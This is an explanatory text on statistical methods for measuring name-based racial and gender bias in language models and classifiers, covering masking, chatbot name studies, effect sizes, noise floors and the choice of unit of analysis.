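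The usual remedy is to mask the names, replacing all of them with the same word or name before scoring. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), a study of how chatbots respond to people who describe themselves in various ways, replaced each description in the responses with "left-handed", which the researchers considered neutral. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's model Gopher, scored only the continuation, not the opening that mentioned the group. This is simpler but incomplete, because a continuation may repeat the name. In Huang and colleagues' tests, 28% of the continuations from a model trained on news articles mentioned the name, as did 54% of those from a model trained on Wikipedia.

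Masking has limits of its own:

- A program can miss nicknames, surnames and misspellings. A remark about the name itself may make no sense after the replacement.
- Other clues remain. A classifier may mark down a story because it mentions a township, even if the story is warm, and masking the character's name does not prevent this.
- No replacement is certain to be neutral. Repeating the analysis with several replacements shows whether the choice matters.
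- A name sometimes carries information that the scorer needs. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives the example of comparing someone to Gandhi, where a different name ought to change the sentiment.
- Masking only works when the scorer is a measuring tool. In template scoring and in rating tasks, the scorer's response to the name is what the researcher wants to measure.

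Huang and colleagues instead compared three scorers, two of them trained classifiers and the third a count of positive and negative words from a list. The word counter had no learned associations with names, although a word list can still mis-score sentences if it counts the names Joy and Grace as positive words. It was also much less accurate, labelling 69.6% of a set of test sentences correctly against 92.7% for the better documented of the two classifiers. Its scores tracked human ratings less closely too, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.75 and 0.79. Agreement among such different scorers makes it less likely that one scorer's bias produced the gap.

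### Asking a language model to rate or label a passage

Here the researcher inserts the names into longer passages and asks the language model itself for a rating or label. This resembles how companies and researchers use these models, for instance to sort documents or assess applicants. No separate scorer can introduce a bias, but the answer depends on the question and the scale the model is given.

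Young and Matthews had models rate the severity of pain in six medical cases under 16 full names, with five runs for each case and name. Llama 3.2 3B's mean rating was 7.33 for every name. Gemma 3 12B's means ranged from 7.67 for Greg Baker to 7.83 for several others, including Emily Walsh and Mei Chen. If the ratings were whole numbers, as the means suggest, a one-point change in five of a name's 30 ratings would account for the entire range. The four Black-associated names averaged about 0.02 points higher than the four White-associated ones.

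Coarse ratings can hide a slight preference. A model may give 7 a slightly higher probability for one name than for another and still answer 8 for both. Yes-or-no labels are coarser still. In Törnberg's annotation study, for example, models answered 1 if a statement was more likely than not to be true and 0 otherwise. If researchers can see the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer, they can use those probabilities to calculate a weighted average and detect shifts that leave the chosen answer unchanged.

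In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) scored models this way. They also wrote passages in which the text alone determined the right label. For example, if partners asked someone to verify funding claims and the claims collapsed, the right label was "not credible" whoever had made them. A model whose label changed with the name was relying on something other than the evidence. The study covered politicians, countries and companies, not race-associated names, but its design would suit such names well.

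Elbouanani and colleagues had a language model generate about 1,000 passages for each task and checked whether they gave the same results as real text. For one large Llama model in English, bias scores from generated and real text correlated at 0.88 to 0.95 across five tests, which supports using generated passages. Their scores make it harder to judge how large a difference is, because they divided each difference by the standard deviation across all the names in the same passage. If a model's output barely varies across names, a tiny difference can still produce a large score.

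A rating question can also look like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) studied how this affects measurements of gender bias and recommended evaluations that do not look like evaluations to the model. Models may also respond to any change in a prompt, whatever the change means. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes adding baselines so that a study does not attribute the general effect of editing a prompt to race or gender. For names, a natural baseline is the effect of swapping two names from the same racial group. The effect of a swap between groups matters only to the extent that it differs from this baseline.

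### Giving a chatbot's users different names

When the name belongs to the user, the researcher sends the chatbot the same request under two names and asks a judge to compare the answers. The largest published example is the study by Eloundou and colleagues. They took 1.1 million first messages from paying ChatGPT users and had a language model sort them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story, debugging code and recommending restaurants, across nine domains. These tasks covered about 30% of the requests they examined, so they also used a separate random sample to represent requests in general.

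For race, the study used 320 names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. It compared each of the first three groups with the White group, always within the same gender. The chatbot received the name through either its stored memories about the user or the profile that users can write for themselves. For every request, the study drew two names per group, which gave four pairs of answers for GPT-4o to judge.

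The judge rated the quality of the answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone. Quality did not differ significantly between racial groups in GPT-4o mini's answers to a random sample of English chats. This result is more useful than equal sentiment scores would be, because a friendly answer can still be wrong.

Equal quality does not rule out stereotypes. To correct the count of stereotyped pairs for chance, Eloundou and colleagues calculated a net rate:

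net rate = share of pairs that fit a stereotype − share of pairs that fit its reverse

If 3.0% of pairs fit the stereotype and 2.5% fit the reverse, the net rate is 0.5%. This subtraction can hide stereotyping, since a model that follows a stereotype on some requests and reverses it on others could have a net rate near zero. Separate results for each task make this pattern easier to spot.

When the researchers told the judge which answer had gone to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. To correct this, they hid the groups and had the judge match each answer to the user who would stereotypically receive it. They also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, in case the judge was biased towards the first answer.

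Net rates were generally lower for racial stereotypes than for gender stereotypes, whose rates were below 0.1% on random requests. Travel was an exception, partly because the chatbot might recommend an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. The researchers also had the judge search for any consistent differences, harmful or not. It picked the answer to the user with the Asian-associated name as more formal in 50.9% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. In the reported run, no difference between answers to Black and White users was significant after correction for the number of features tested.

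How far to trust the racial results depends on the judge. Eloundou and colleagues asked people to rate some of the same pairs, using public requests for privacy, and compared their average ratings with the judge's:

| Stereotypes about | Correlation between judge and people | Pairs where both pointed the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White people | 0.75 | 68% |
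| Black and White people | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White people | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender comparison used only 50 pairs, so these correlations are imprecise, but the Hispanic correlation is too low to support firm conclusions. Switching the judge to Llama 3.1 405B improved agreement with people on Hispanic stereotypes (0.69) but left it about the same on Black ones (0.66), so the change did not solve the problem overall. A judge that misses racial stereotypes makes the net rate too low, so the low racial rates are weaker evidence than the gender rates.

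The small differences may also be partly due to the instructions that accompany a user's profile, which state that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and that the chatbot should acknowledge it only when a request directly relates to it. For gender, stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from stored memories rather than the profile. Results could differ for another chatbot, or for the same model without these instructions.

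The main advantage of this procedure is that it uses real requests, but other researchers cannot repeat the study on the same data because of privacy. OpenAI has since published results from the same evaluation in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The method covers only the first answer in a conversation, because a different first answer could change what the user writes next. It also keeps the request the same when the names are swapped, so it cannot detect whether a chatbot gives worse answers to some ways of writing, although people in different groups may write differently and ask about different things.

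## Computing the gap and stating its size

A study with forty names and a hundred sentences produces 4,000 scores, which the researcher has to reduce to a few numbers. Five measures are common. In the formulas, W stands for White-associated names and B for Black-associated names.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean gap | average of all W scores − average of all B scores | How far apart are the two groups' averages? |
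| Paired gap | average over sentences of (W score − B score in the same sentence) | How much does a score change when only the name changes? |
| Difference in yes-rates | share of "yes" answers for W − share for B | How many more people in a hundred get a "yes"? |
| Cohen's d | gap / standard deviation | How large is the gap beside some other variation in the scores? |
| Range | highest group average − lowest group average | How far apart are the extremes among several groups? |

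The raw gap and the paired gap are equal if every name appears in every sentence and no score is missing. But scores are sometimes missing because a model refuses to answer, or answers in a form the researcher's program cannot read. Suppose there are ten names in each group, and a happy sentence scores 0.80 and a sad one 0.20 whatever the name, so both groups average 0.50. If the sad sentence has no score for two of the Black-associated names, the average for that group rises to 0.53, and the raw gap becomes −0.03. The paired gap is still zero, because it compares the groups within each sentence.

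The importance of a difference in yes-rates depends on how common "yes" is. The callback gap of 3.2 percentage points in the résumé experiment meant 50% more callbacks for one group. If the rates had been 96.5% and 93.3%, the same gap would have meant only 3% more. The difference can also hide changes that cancel out. If swapping the names in 100 cases turns ten acceptances into rejections and ten rejections into acceptances, the yes-rates stay equal although a fifth of the decisions changed. Some researchers therefore also report the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes with the name.

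The range is convenient when a study compares six or eight groups. But like the Wasserstein distance, it has no sign, and it tends to grow with the number of groups even if a model treats them all alike.

### One gap, three values of Cohen's d

Researchers use Cohen's d to compare results from different scales. A gap of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is the same share of the scale as a gap of one point on a scale from 0 to 100. Cohen's d removes the units by dividing each gap by a standard deviation from its own study. However, a name-swap study contains several standard deviations, and they can differ greatly.

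In an invented example, a classifier scores the same set of sentences with both lists of names. The scores average 0.51 with White-associated names and 0.50 with Black-associated names, so the gap is 0.01.

| Standard deviation of | Its value | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| All sentence scores | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Name averages | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Paired differences | 0.01 | 1.0 |

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same gap is therefore negligible, medium or large depending on the denominator.

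Sentiment scores vary widely because sentences cover different subjects, such as funerals and parties. Dividing the gap between the two groups' mean scores by the standard deviation of the scores gives the effect size d, which compares the effect of the name with the variation due to everything else in the text. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.05 means that a random sentence with a White-associated name outscores a random sentence with a Black-associated name about 51% of the time.

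A name average is one name's mean score over all the sentences. Every name appears in the same sentences, so differences in sentence content cancel out, and the averages vary much less than the individual sentence scores. With a d of 0.5, a randomly chosen White-associated name has a higher average than a randomly chosen Black-associated name about 64% of the time.

The paired differences, one for each sentence, show how consistent the gap is across sentences. A d of 1.0 means that White-associated names score higher in about 84% of the sentences, even if only slightly.

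Statisticians write this last version as d_z. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* calls it a signal-to-noise measure and notes that it equals the t-statistic divided by the square root of the number of pairs. A reader can use that formula to calculate d_z from a paper that reports only a paired t-test.

Name swaps tend to make d_z large. If the scores for the two groups have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r across sentences, then

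SD of paired differences = SD of scores × √(2 × (1 − r))

When r is 0.5, the two standard deviations are equal. Above 0.5, the paired differences vary less than the scores, so d_z is larger than a d based on the scores. Changing one name leaves the rest of a sentence untouched, so r is usually close to 1. In the running example, r is about 0.999, which makes d_z twenty times as large as the d based on all sentence scores.

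Researchers disagree about whether that makes d_z an exaggeration. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a guide for researchers, cites the argument that a high correlation makes an effect easier to notice without making it bigger. The guide generally recommends other versions of d for paired data but describes d_z as defensible in some situations. For name swaps, d_z is a reasonable measure of consistency but a poor measure of how much the name matters to the final score.

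When the list of names is short, d values based on name averages also tend to overestimate the true effect. A standard correction in *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* multiplies d by 1 − 3 / (4N − 9), where N is the total number of observations in both groups. This lowers d by about 10% with five names per group and by about 2% with twenty.

Readers can't interpret a value of d unless they know the standard deviation used as its denominator. In a name comparison, d = 0.5 could correspond to a gap of one hundredth of the scale or one tenth. Papers should therefore also report the raw gap, in the units of the original score.

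### The Word Embedding Association Test

Some of the largest values of d for race-associated names come from word embeddings. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) is the final version of the 2016 study that used names from the résumé experiment. Its Word Embedding Association Test is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair names with pleasant and unpleasant words. The embedding test uses the closeness of words in an embedding instead of reaction times.

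One can picture each word's list of numbers in the embedding, 300 of them here, as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two words is 1 if their arrows point the same way and 0 if the arrows are at right angles. For each name w, the test calculates

s(w) = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words

The effect size compares the two groups of names:

d = (average s for European American names − average s for African American names) / standard deviation of s over all the names

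To get a p-value, Caliskan and colleagues used a permutation test. They pooled the names and considered the ways of splitting them into two groups of equal size. With 16 names per group, there are about 601 million splits. The p-value is the share of these that produce a larger difference than the split by race. If the names' positions in the embedding were unrelated to race, many of the other splits would produce a larger difference.

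Their main embedding, GloVe, was trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They repeated the tests with word2vec, which was trained on a smaller collection of Google News articles.

| Source of names | Names per group | Pleasant and unpleasant words | d in GloVe | d in word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 study of reaction times | 32 | 25 of each | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Résumé experiment | 16 (GloVe), 18 (word2vec) | 25 of each | 1.50 | 1.24 |
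| Résumé experiment | 16 (GloVe), 18 (word2vec) | 8 of each | 1.28 | 0.72 |

In every row, European American names were closer to the pleasant words, with p-values of 0.01 or lower. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found the same direction using longer lists of emotional words. The direction is therefore well supported for these embeddings, but the size varies. For the 1998 names, d in word2vec was less than half its value in GloVe. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the rarer names appear infrequently in the news articles, which makes their positions less reliable.

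A large d in this test does not guarantee a low p-value, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also notes. In word2vec, the comparison with 32 names per group gave a d of 0.58 and a p-value of at most 0.01. A comparison of mathematics and arts words gave a larger d (0.97) but a higher p-value (0.027), because it used only eight words per group.

An embedding d of 1.41 and a sentence-score d of 0.05 are not comparable, so their ratio does not show that embeddings are 28 times as biased as classifiers.

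The numerator is a difference between cosines, and Caliskan and colleagues say that such distances have no intuitive interpretation. The method doesn't score sentences, so the result doesn't show how much a name would change a sentence's score.

The denominator includes only the variation between names, because there are no sentences to add more. In the running example, changing the denominator from the standard deviation of sentence scores to that of name averages raised d from 0.05 to about 0.5. If the standard deviation of name averages within each group were 0.006 instead of 0.02, applying the Word Embedding Association Test's formula to those averages would give a d of 1.28. That matches one of the GloVe results, but the gap in sentence scores would still be 0.01.

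The denominator of this d is calculated from both groups together, so a wider gap between the groups also increases the denominator. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note in the 2016 draft that d therefore cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when every name within a group has the same s but the two groups differ. An ordinary Cohen's d divides by the variation within groups and has no such limit. A d of 1.41 here corresponds to an ordinary Cohen's d of about 2.0.

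Finally, the test is relative. A positive d shows that European American names lean more towards the pleasant words than African American names do. African American names may still lie closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, since s can be positive for both groups.

Caliskan and colleagues warn that their effect sizes are also not directly comparable with those from people, because the "subjects" in their test are words. The 1998 study found a d of 1.17 among 26 participants, which is close to the GloVe values.

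### The noise floor and the number of groups

Researchers can also compare a gap with the noise floor, which is the difference between repeated runs of the same input. If two runs with the same name typically differ by three points, a three-point difference between single runs with two different names is unremarkable.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise for models making decisions about fictitious job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. Each profile left out anything that would suggest race or gender, and the researchers submitted it under six full names, one for a man and one for a woman from each of three groups (White, Black and Hispanic). The model returned a yes-or-no decision and a score, from 0 to 100 for job applicants and from 1 to 5 for the others. Three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions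 in all.

Haiku gave the same score again on only 35% of repeated prompts. Llama changed its score on about 3% of them even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. A study therefore has to measure the noise even at that setting.

Morla and colleagues summarised the six scores for each profile by subtracting the lowest from the highest, then averaged these ranges over all profiles. In an early draft, they divided this average by the average difference between two runs of the same prompt. The ratio was about 2.4, and they took it as evidence of substantial disparity between groups.

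The mistake was to compare a range over six scores with a difference between two. Adding scores can widen a range but never narrow it, so a range over six tends to be larger even when there is no bias. For example, the numbers on two fair dice differ by 1.94 on average, while the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by 4.12 on average.

The exact factor for scores follows from a short argument. Pick any point x on the scale. The range of k scores covers x unless all k scores fall below it or all k fall above it. If F(x) is the probability that one score falls below x, the probability that the range covers x is 1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k. Adding up this probability along the whole scale gives the average length of the range:

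average range of k scores = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

For noise that follows a bell curve, the answer is a constant times the standard deviation of the noise. Factories have long used these constants to monitor production, and the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists 1.128 for two values and 2.534 for six. SAS's *D2 Function*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, gives the same integral. The ratio is

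2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25

The standard deviation cancels out, so the factor is the same for a noisy model and a steady one. It depends on the number of groups:

| Groups compared | Average range divided by average difference between two runs, with no bias |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.73 |

Dividing the draft's ratio of 2.4 by 2.25 gives about 1.07, so almost all of the apparent disparity came from the mismatch. The June 2026 abstract of *AgentFairBench* presents the 2.4 as a warning to other researchers.

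Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose a model says "yes" 10% of the time at random, whatever the name. Two decisions about the same profile will differ 18% of the time, but six decisions will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time. A flip rate that counts any disagreement among six groups should therefore be compared with a noise floor that also uses six decisions.

The correction is to compare ranges over equal numbers of scores. A researcher can multiply the two-run difference by the factor in the table, or draw sets of six values from the noise in repeated runs and calculate their average range. Morla and colleagues chose the second method because it does not assume that the noise follows a bell curve. They also scaled the noise separately for each profile, since a model's scores may vary little between runs for one applicant and a lot for another.

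Morla and colleagues calculated ratios for 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, some of which reused the same data. The correction reduced the number of ratios above 1 from 32 to 10.

Even a corrected ratio can mislead, because it still depends on how much a model's scores vary between repeated runs. When Haiku was told to reason step by step in assessing job applicants, the six scores for an applicant spanned 14.6 points on average, but the ratio was only 1.02 because repeated runs also varied widely. When the prompt let Llama ask for more information, its scores spanned 1.2 points, yet the ratio was 17.2 because repeated runs were nearly identical. Morla and colleagues excluded the Llama ratio and five similar ones from their summary.

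### What remained after the correction

The main analysis excluded the duplicated data and covered 34 combinations. Among the 23 with a usable noise floor, the median ratio was 0.88, so scores for different names typically varied slightly less than expected from repeated runs. Only two ratios were clearly above 1, both for Llama, and the same groups did not consistently score higher or lower in either case.

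This comparison can miss a small but consistent gap. Suppose a model takes two points off every applicant in one group, while its scores also vary randomly by five points. The range for each applicant will barely change, because the highest and lowest scores depend mostly on noise. But the noise averages out over many applicants, so the group's mean falls by about two points.

Morla and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They averaged each group's scores over all the profiles and took the range of the six averages. They then shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often a shuffled range was at least as large as the real one. The average range within profiles would not work for this test, because shuffling the labels does not change any profile's highest or lowest score.

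Four of the 34 combinations still showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, all of them for job applicants and none for lending or medical triage. The four were Sonnet and Llama deciding directly, and Sonnet and Fable after an instruction to simulate a debate between two reviewers. Other reasonable corrections would have left three or six. The June version, which tested only Haiku with half as many job applicants, had found no significant differences after correction.

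The surviving effects are small. The standard deviation of the six groups' effects was 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of the noise between runs, a ratio that should not be read as the usual Cohen's d for two groups. If five groups scored alike and one scored lower, a ratio of 0.31 would put that group about 0.76 noise standard deviations below the others. In the original units, the highest and lowest group averages differed by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100, the same order of magnitude as the gap of 0.01 in the running example.

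In all four combinations, names associated with White men scored lowest, the reverse of what most name studies set out to find. The decisions differed in the same direction in the combination with the largest difference, where Sonnet, deciding directly, advanced 50.0% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. With 24 profiles and two runs each, those rates correspond to 24 and 31 acceptances out of 48.

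The direction has some support beyond these four results. Morla and colleagues added twelve new applicant profiles to an original twelve, so they could check each set separately for each of the four models. White men's names came last in seven of the eight comparisons and second to last in the other. All the models saw the same profiles and names, so the eight comparisons are not independent.

One result also counts against a general pattern. Haiku scored Black men's names lowest, and its group averages differed by 4.54 points, more than in any of the four surviving combinations, though the result narrowly missed significance. The significance test shows that the group labels mattered, but not which group was truly lowest. Each group had only five names, such as Greg Walsh and Geoffrey Schroeder for White men, so the study cannot separate an effect of race and gender from an effect of those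 particular names.

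## Testing one gap for significance: what counts as an independent observation

More profiles or repeated runs would not fix that weakness, because each group would still have only five names. Every significance test depends on its unit of analysis, which is what it counts as one independent observation. A study with 40 names and 144 sentences can count sentences, names or single scores, and the same gap may be highly significant by one count but not by another. The 2018 study that introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus counted sentences.

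### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad used a competition in which 50 teams entered systems that rated tweets for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence. The organisers gave the teams ordinary tweets, which decided the ranking, and the corpus, whose origin they did not reveal until the competition was over. Because teams could enter up to five tasks, the 50 teams made 219 submissions. Their methods, such as support vector machines and recurrent neural networks, predate today's large language models.

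Each of the corpus's eleven templates has a blank for a person. Seven also have a blank for one of twenty emotion words, and the other four are neutral ("I saw ... in the market"). Filling in the emotion words gives 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 templates with only the person left blank. Kiritchenko and Mohammad filled that blank with 40 first names, ten for each combination of race and gender, and with 20 phrases such as "my sister". Of the resulting 8,640 sentences, 5,760 contain names.

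For race, the study reduced each of the 144 templates to one number, the difference between a system's average scores for the two groups of names. A paired t-test then checked whether the 144 differences averaged zero. Every submission was tested once for race and once for gender, making 438 tests in all. To correct for running so many tests, the study called a result significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

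Despite this threshold, 186 of the 219 submissions showed a significant racial gap. In 151 of them, African American names raised the scores for anger, fear and sadness, or lowered those for joy and valence, which matches the stereotype that associates African Americans with negative emotions. In the other 35, the gap went the opposite way.

| Task | Submissions | Significant, stereotyped direction | Significant, opposite direction | Not significant | Average difference in the stereotyped group |
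|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 28 | 7 | 11 | 0.008 |
| Fear | 46 | 29 | 12 | 5 | 0.011 |
| Joy | 45 | 30 | 7 | 8 | 0.012 |
| Sadness | 46 | 35 | 5 | 6 | 0.012 |
| Valence | 36 | 29 | 4 | 3 | 0.011 |

The averages in the last column cover only the sentences in which the difference was in the stereotyped direction, so the overall gaps were somewhat smaller. On valence, for example, the sentences with a difference in the opposite direction had an average gap of 0.003.

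The 151-to-35 split among submissions is weaker evidence than it would be if the submissions were independent. They came from only 50 teams, many systems used the same kinds of word lists and embeddings, and all of them scored the same 40 names. If the 20 African American names had unusually negative associations for some reason other than race, many systems would have shown the same gap.

### Why gaps of one hundredth passed a strict test

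The t-statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error. With 144 pairs, a p-value below 0.05 requires a t of about 2, and one below 0.05/438 requires a t of about 4, so the stricter threshold only doubles the gap needed for significance. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by 12, the square root of 144, so any mean difference larger than about a third of a standard deviation passes the stricter threshold.

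That standard deviation was small for three reasons. The classifiers were deterministic, so there was no random variation between runs. The pairing removed the large differences between happy and sad sentences. Each side used the same twenty names in every pair, so the peculiarities of individual names became part of the gap instead of adding to the scatter.

Suppose a classifier treats 39 of the 40 names identically but lowers the score of any sentence containing Ebony by 0.10. The average for the African American names is then 0.10 / 20 = 0.005 lower in every template. Because this difference never varies, a paired t-test across templates gives an infinite t-statistic and the result is significant at any threshold, although the classifier has reacted to only one name. A test comparing the twenty name averages in one group with the twenty in the other would give a t of 1 and a p-value of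 0.32.

A simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up can produce such constant differences, because swapping one name for another shifts every sentence's score by the same amount. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested their own baseline system, which looked only at single words. Its racial differences spanned less than 0.002 across all 144 templates and went against the stereotype on every task except joy.

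On fear, the five submissions without a significant gap changed their scores more when the names changed than the 29 in the stereotyped group did. Their average differences were 0.017 in each direction, compared with 0.011, but neither group's names consistently got the higher scores. The test is more likely to find a gap significant when the differences are consistent. Most of the submissions without a significant gap also did worse at rating the tweets, perhaps because less accurate systems are less consistent.

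Even 144 overstates the number of independent observations, because 140 of the templates are versions of seven sentences with different emotion words. "The conversation with Ebony was gloomy" and "The conversation with Ebony was grim" are hardly separate pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, every version of a sentence would show the same difference, and there would be eleven independent results, seven from these sentences and four from the other templates. If those eleven had a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, t would be 3.3 and p about 0.008, which is above the significance threshold of 0.0001.

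### The same gap with names as the unit

In the running example, White-associated names score 0.01 higher, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the name averages within each group have a standard deviation of 0.02. With 144 templates, the standard error is 0.01 / 12 = 0.0008 and t is 12. With 20 names in each group, the calculation is

standard error = 0.02 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.0063

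and t is 0.01 / 0.0063, or about 1.6. The p-value is 0.12, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.003 to +0.023. The two tests use the same scores but support different claims.

| Unit of analysis | Observations | Standard error | t | p | Claim that a significant result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 144 pairs | 0.0008 | 12 | far below 0.0001 | These 40 names get different scores in sentences of this kind |
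| Name | 20 per group | 0.0063 | 1.6 | 0.12 | Names of this kind get different scores in these 144 templates |
| Both | 144 templates, 20 names per group | 0.0064 | 1.6 | 0.12 | Names of this kind get different scores in sentences of this kind |

The last row is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The names account for about 98% of that sum, so thousands of extra templates would barely change the result.

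The claim "This classifier scores Black-associated names lower" is about Black-associated names in general, and the template test does not support it. If race made no difference and a researcher drew two lists of twenty names from a single group, the template test would still find a significant difference between the lists about 80% of the time at the usual threshold of 0.05, given the standard deviations of the running example. At a threshold of 0.05/438, it would find one about 60% of the time. Correcting for the number of tests does not fix this, because the standard error leaves out the variation between names.

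How far this undermines the 2018 results depends on how much scores varied between names within each group. The published figures don't show that variation because they start from averages over twenty names. Word embeddings provide separate support for the broader claim. Kiritchenko and Mohammad took their names from the study by Caliskan and colleagues, whose permutation test did use names as the unit and still found p-values of 0.01 or lower. But that test measured closeness to pleasant words, not sentiment scores. The 2018 study is strong evidence that most of the systems scored these two lists differently, but only suggestive evidence about other names.

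### Where the argument comes from

Psychologists who study language met this problem long before anyone tested classifiers. Suppose a researcher times 50 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs and finds that they read the nouns faster. If the test treats each person as an independent observation, a significant result shows that other people would probably read these nouns faster than these verbs. It does not show that people read nouns faster in general, because a few of the chosen verbs may be unusually hard.

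Herbert Clark called this error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. An effect is fixed if the claim concerns only the items in the study, and random if those items stand for a larger set. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises Clark's argument that words have idiosyncrasies just as participants do, and that an analysis has to account for both. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) traces the idea to a 1964 paper by Coleman but credits Clark's with more influence.

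Clark proposed a combined statistic called min F′. It needs one test that counts participants and one that counts items, each expressed as F, which for a comparison of two groups is the square of t:

min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

In a name study, templates can stand in for participants and names for items. In the running example, F₁ is 12² = 144 and F₂ is 1.58² = 2.5, so min F′ is about 2.46. Its square root is 1.57, which matches the last row of the table. Min F′ is never larger than the smaller of the two F values, so even a huge number of templates cannot make up for a weak result across names.

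Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, ran simulations to measure how often each test gives a false positive. In extreme cases, the tests that counted only participants or only items gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Min F′ avoided this but was too conservative when items varied little. Many journals settled for a looser rule, which required both separate tests to be significant. Barr and colleagues found that this rule still produces too many false positives when the size of an effect varies a lot between people and between items.

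Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, applied the argument to research on race. In a typical experiment, participants see photographs of particular African American and White people, and the researcher draws conclusions about their reactions to the two groups. The photographs are a sample, but few analyses treated them as one, partly because the standard methods did not work well when both participants and stimuli were random. Judd and colleagues recommended mixed-effects models and demonstrated them on well-known experiments. First names, like the photographs, are a sample of stimuli used to represent a group.

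### When a fixed list is enough

Someone checking a particular system may not need to generalise to other names. A developer may only want to know whether a new version of a classifier has a larger gap than the old one on the same list of names, or a company may have a list of all its customers' names. If the classifier is deterministic and the test texts are also the only ones of interest, the gap is exactly 0.01 and needs no significance test, only a judgement about whether it is too large.

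Simonsohn and two colleagues go further and argue that researchers have chosen stimuli for the wrong purpose for at least 60 years. In their view, researchers should mainly make sure that their stimuli produce an effect for the supposed reason, rather than that they represent all the stimuli that might have been chosen. Five to ten well-chosen stimuli can then be enough, if the researcher looks at the result for each. Researchers pick names for being distinctive rather than at random, so "names of this kind" can only mean names that the same procedure might have picked.

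The fixed-list reply supports the statement that a system scores these names differently, but not the statement that it does so because of race. Any two lists of twenty names will differ a little, and the variation among names of the same race shows how large a difference to expect. In the running example, two lists from a single group would differ by 0.01 or more about 11% of the time. A developer with a fixed list therefore still has reason to examine the differences between names before calling a gap racial.

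The number of names on a list can also overstate their variety. *LinkedOut* (Simonsohn, 2025) examines an experiment that sent more than 30,000 LinkedIn requests from fictitious young men, using 197 pairs of computer-generated photographs that differed in race. People accepted requests from the White profiles 3 percentage points more often, and the gap varied between pairs no more than chance would predict. This consistency seemed less impressive once Simonsohn saw the photographs, which were so alike that he doubted they showed more than a few different faces. Names may have the same problem. The 2018 list includes Lakisha, Latisha and Tanisha, which share most of their letters, and a model that breaks them into similar tokens may treat them as near-copies.

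### Four ways to bring names into the test

The permutation test that Caliskan and colleagues used for word embeddings also works for sentiment scores, and it requires the fewest assumptions. The researcher averages each name's scores over all the templates, then repeatedly shuffles the race labels among the names and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Shuffling women's and men's names separately is best because it keeps the gender balance of each group the same. If the researcher has matched each Black-associated name with a White-associated name of similar age and frequency, the labels should swap only within those pairs.

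A permutation test has to keep all of a name's scores together when it shuffles the group labels. Morla and colleagues drew one of five names per group for each profile and shuffled the labels separately within each profile. In the real data, an odd name's scores all stay in its own group, but the separate shuffles scatter them across the groups, so one odd name can produce a significant result by itself. Their test therefore treats profiles, rather than names, as the independent observations. Shuffling whole names would have had little power with only five names per group. Ten names can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so a two-sided p-value can't be smaller than 2/252, or about 0.008.

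*Mixed-effects models.* A mixed-effects model estimates all the sources of variation together. For a name study, it can take this form:

score = overall average + race + name + template + (template × race) + remainder

The race term, a fixed effect, is the gap. The name term allows each name to score higher or lower than others in its group. The template term allows for score differences between sentences, such as happy and sad ones, and the template-by-race term allows the gap to differ between sentences. The model treats the last three terms as random draws, estimates how widely each varies, and uses those estimates to calculate the standard error of the gap. The method also works when some scores are missing or when the data aren't scores. Bhetwal and colleagues, for example, modelled the chance that a language model would pick the second of two names.

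A mixed-effects model can still repeat the old error if the researcher includes a term for templates but none for names. Barr and colleagues also warn against leaving out terms like template-by-race, which statisticians call random slopes. Their simulations show that models without them can have extremely high false-positive rates when the effect varies between items. They recommend including every random term the design allows.

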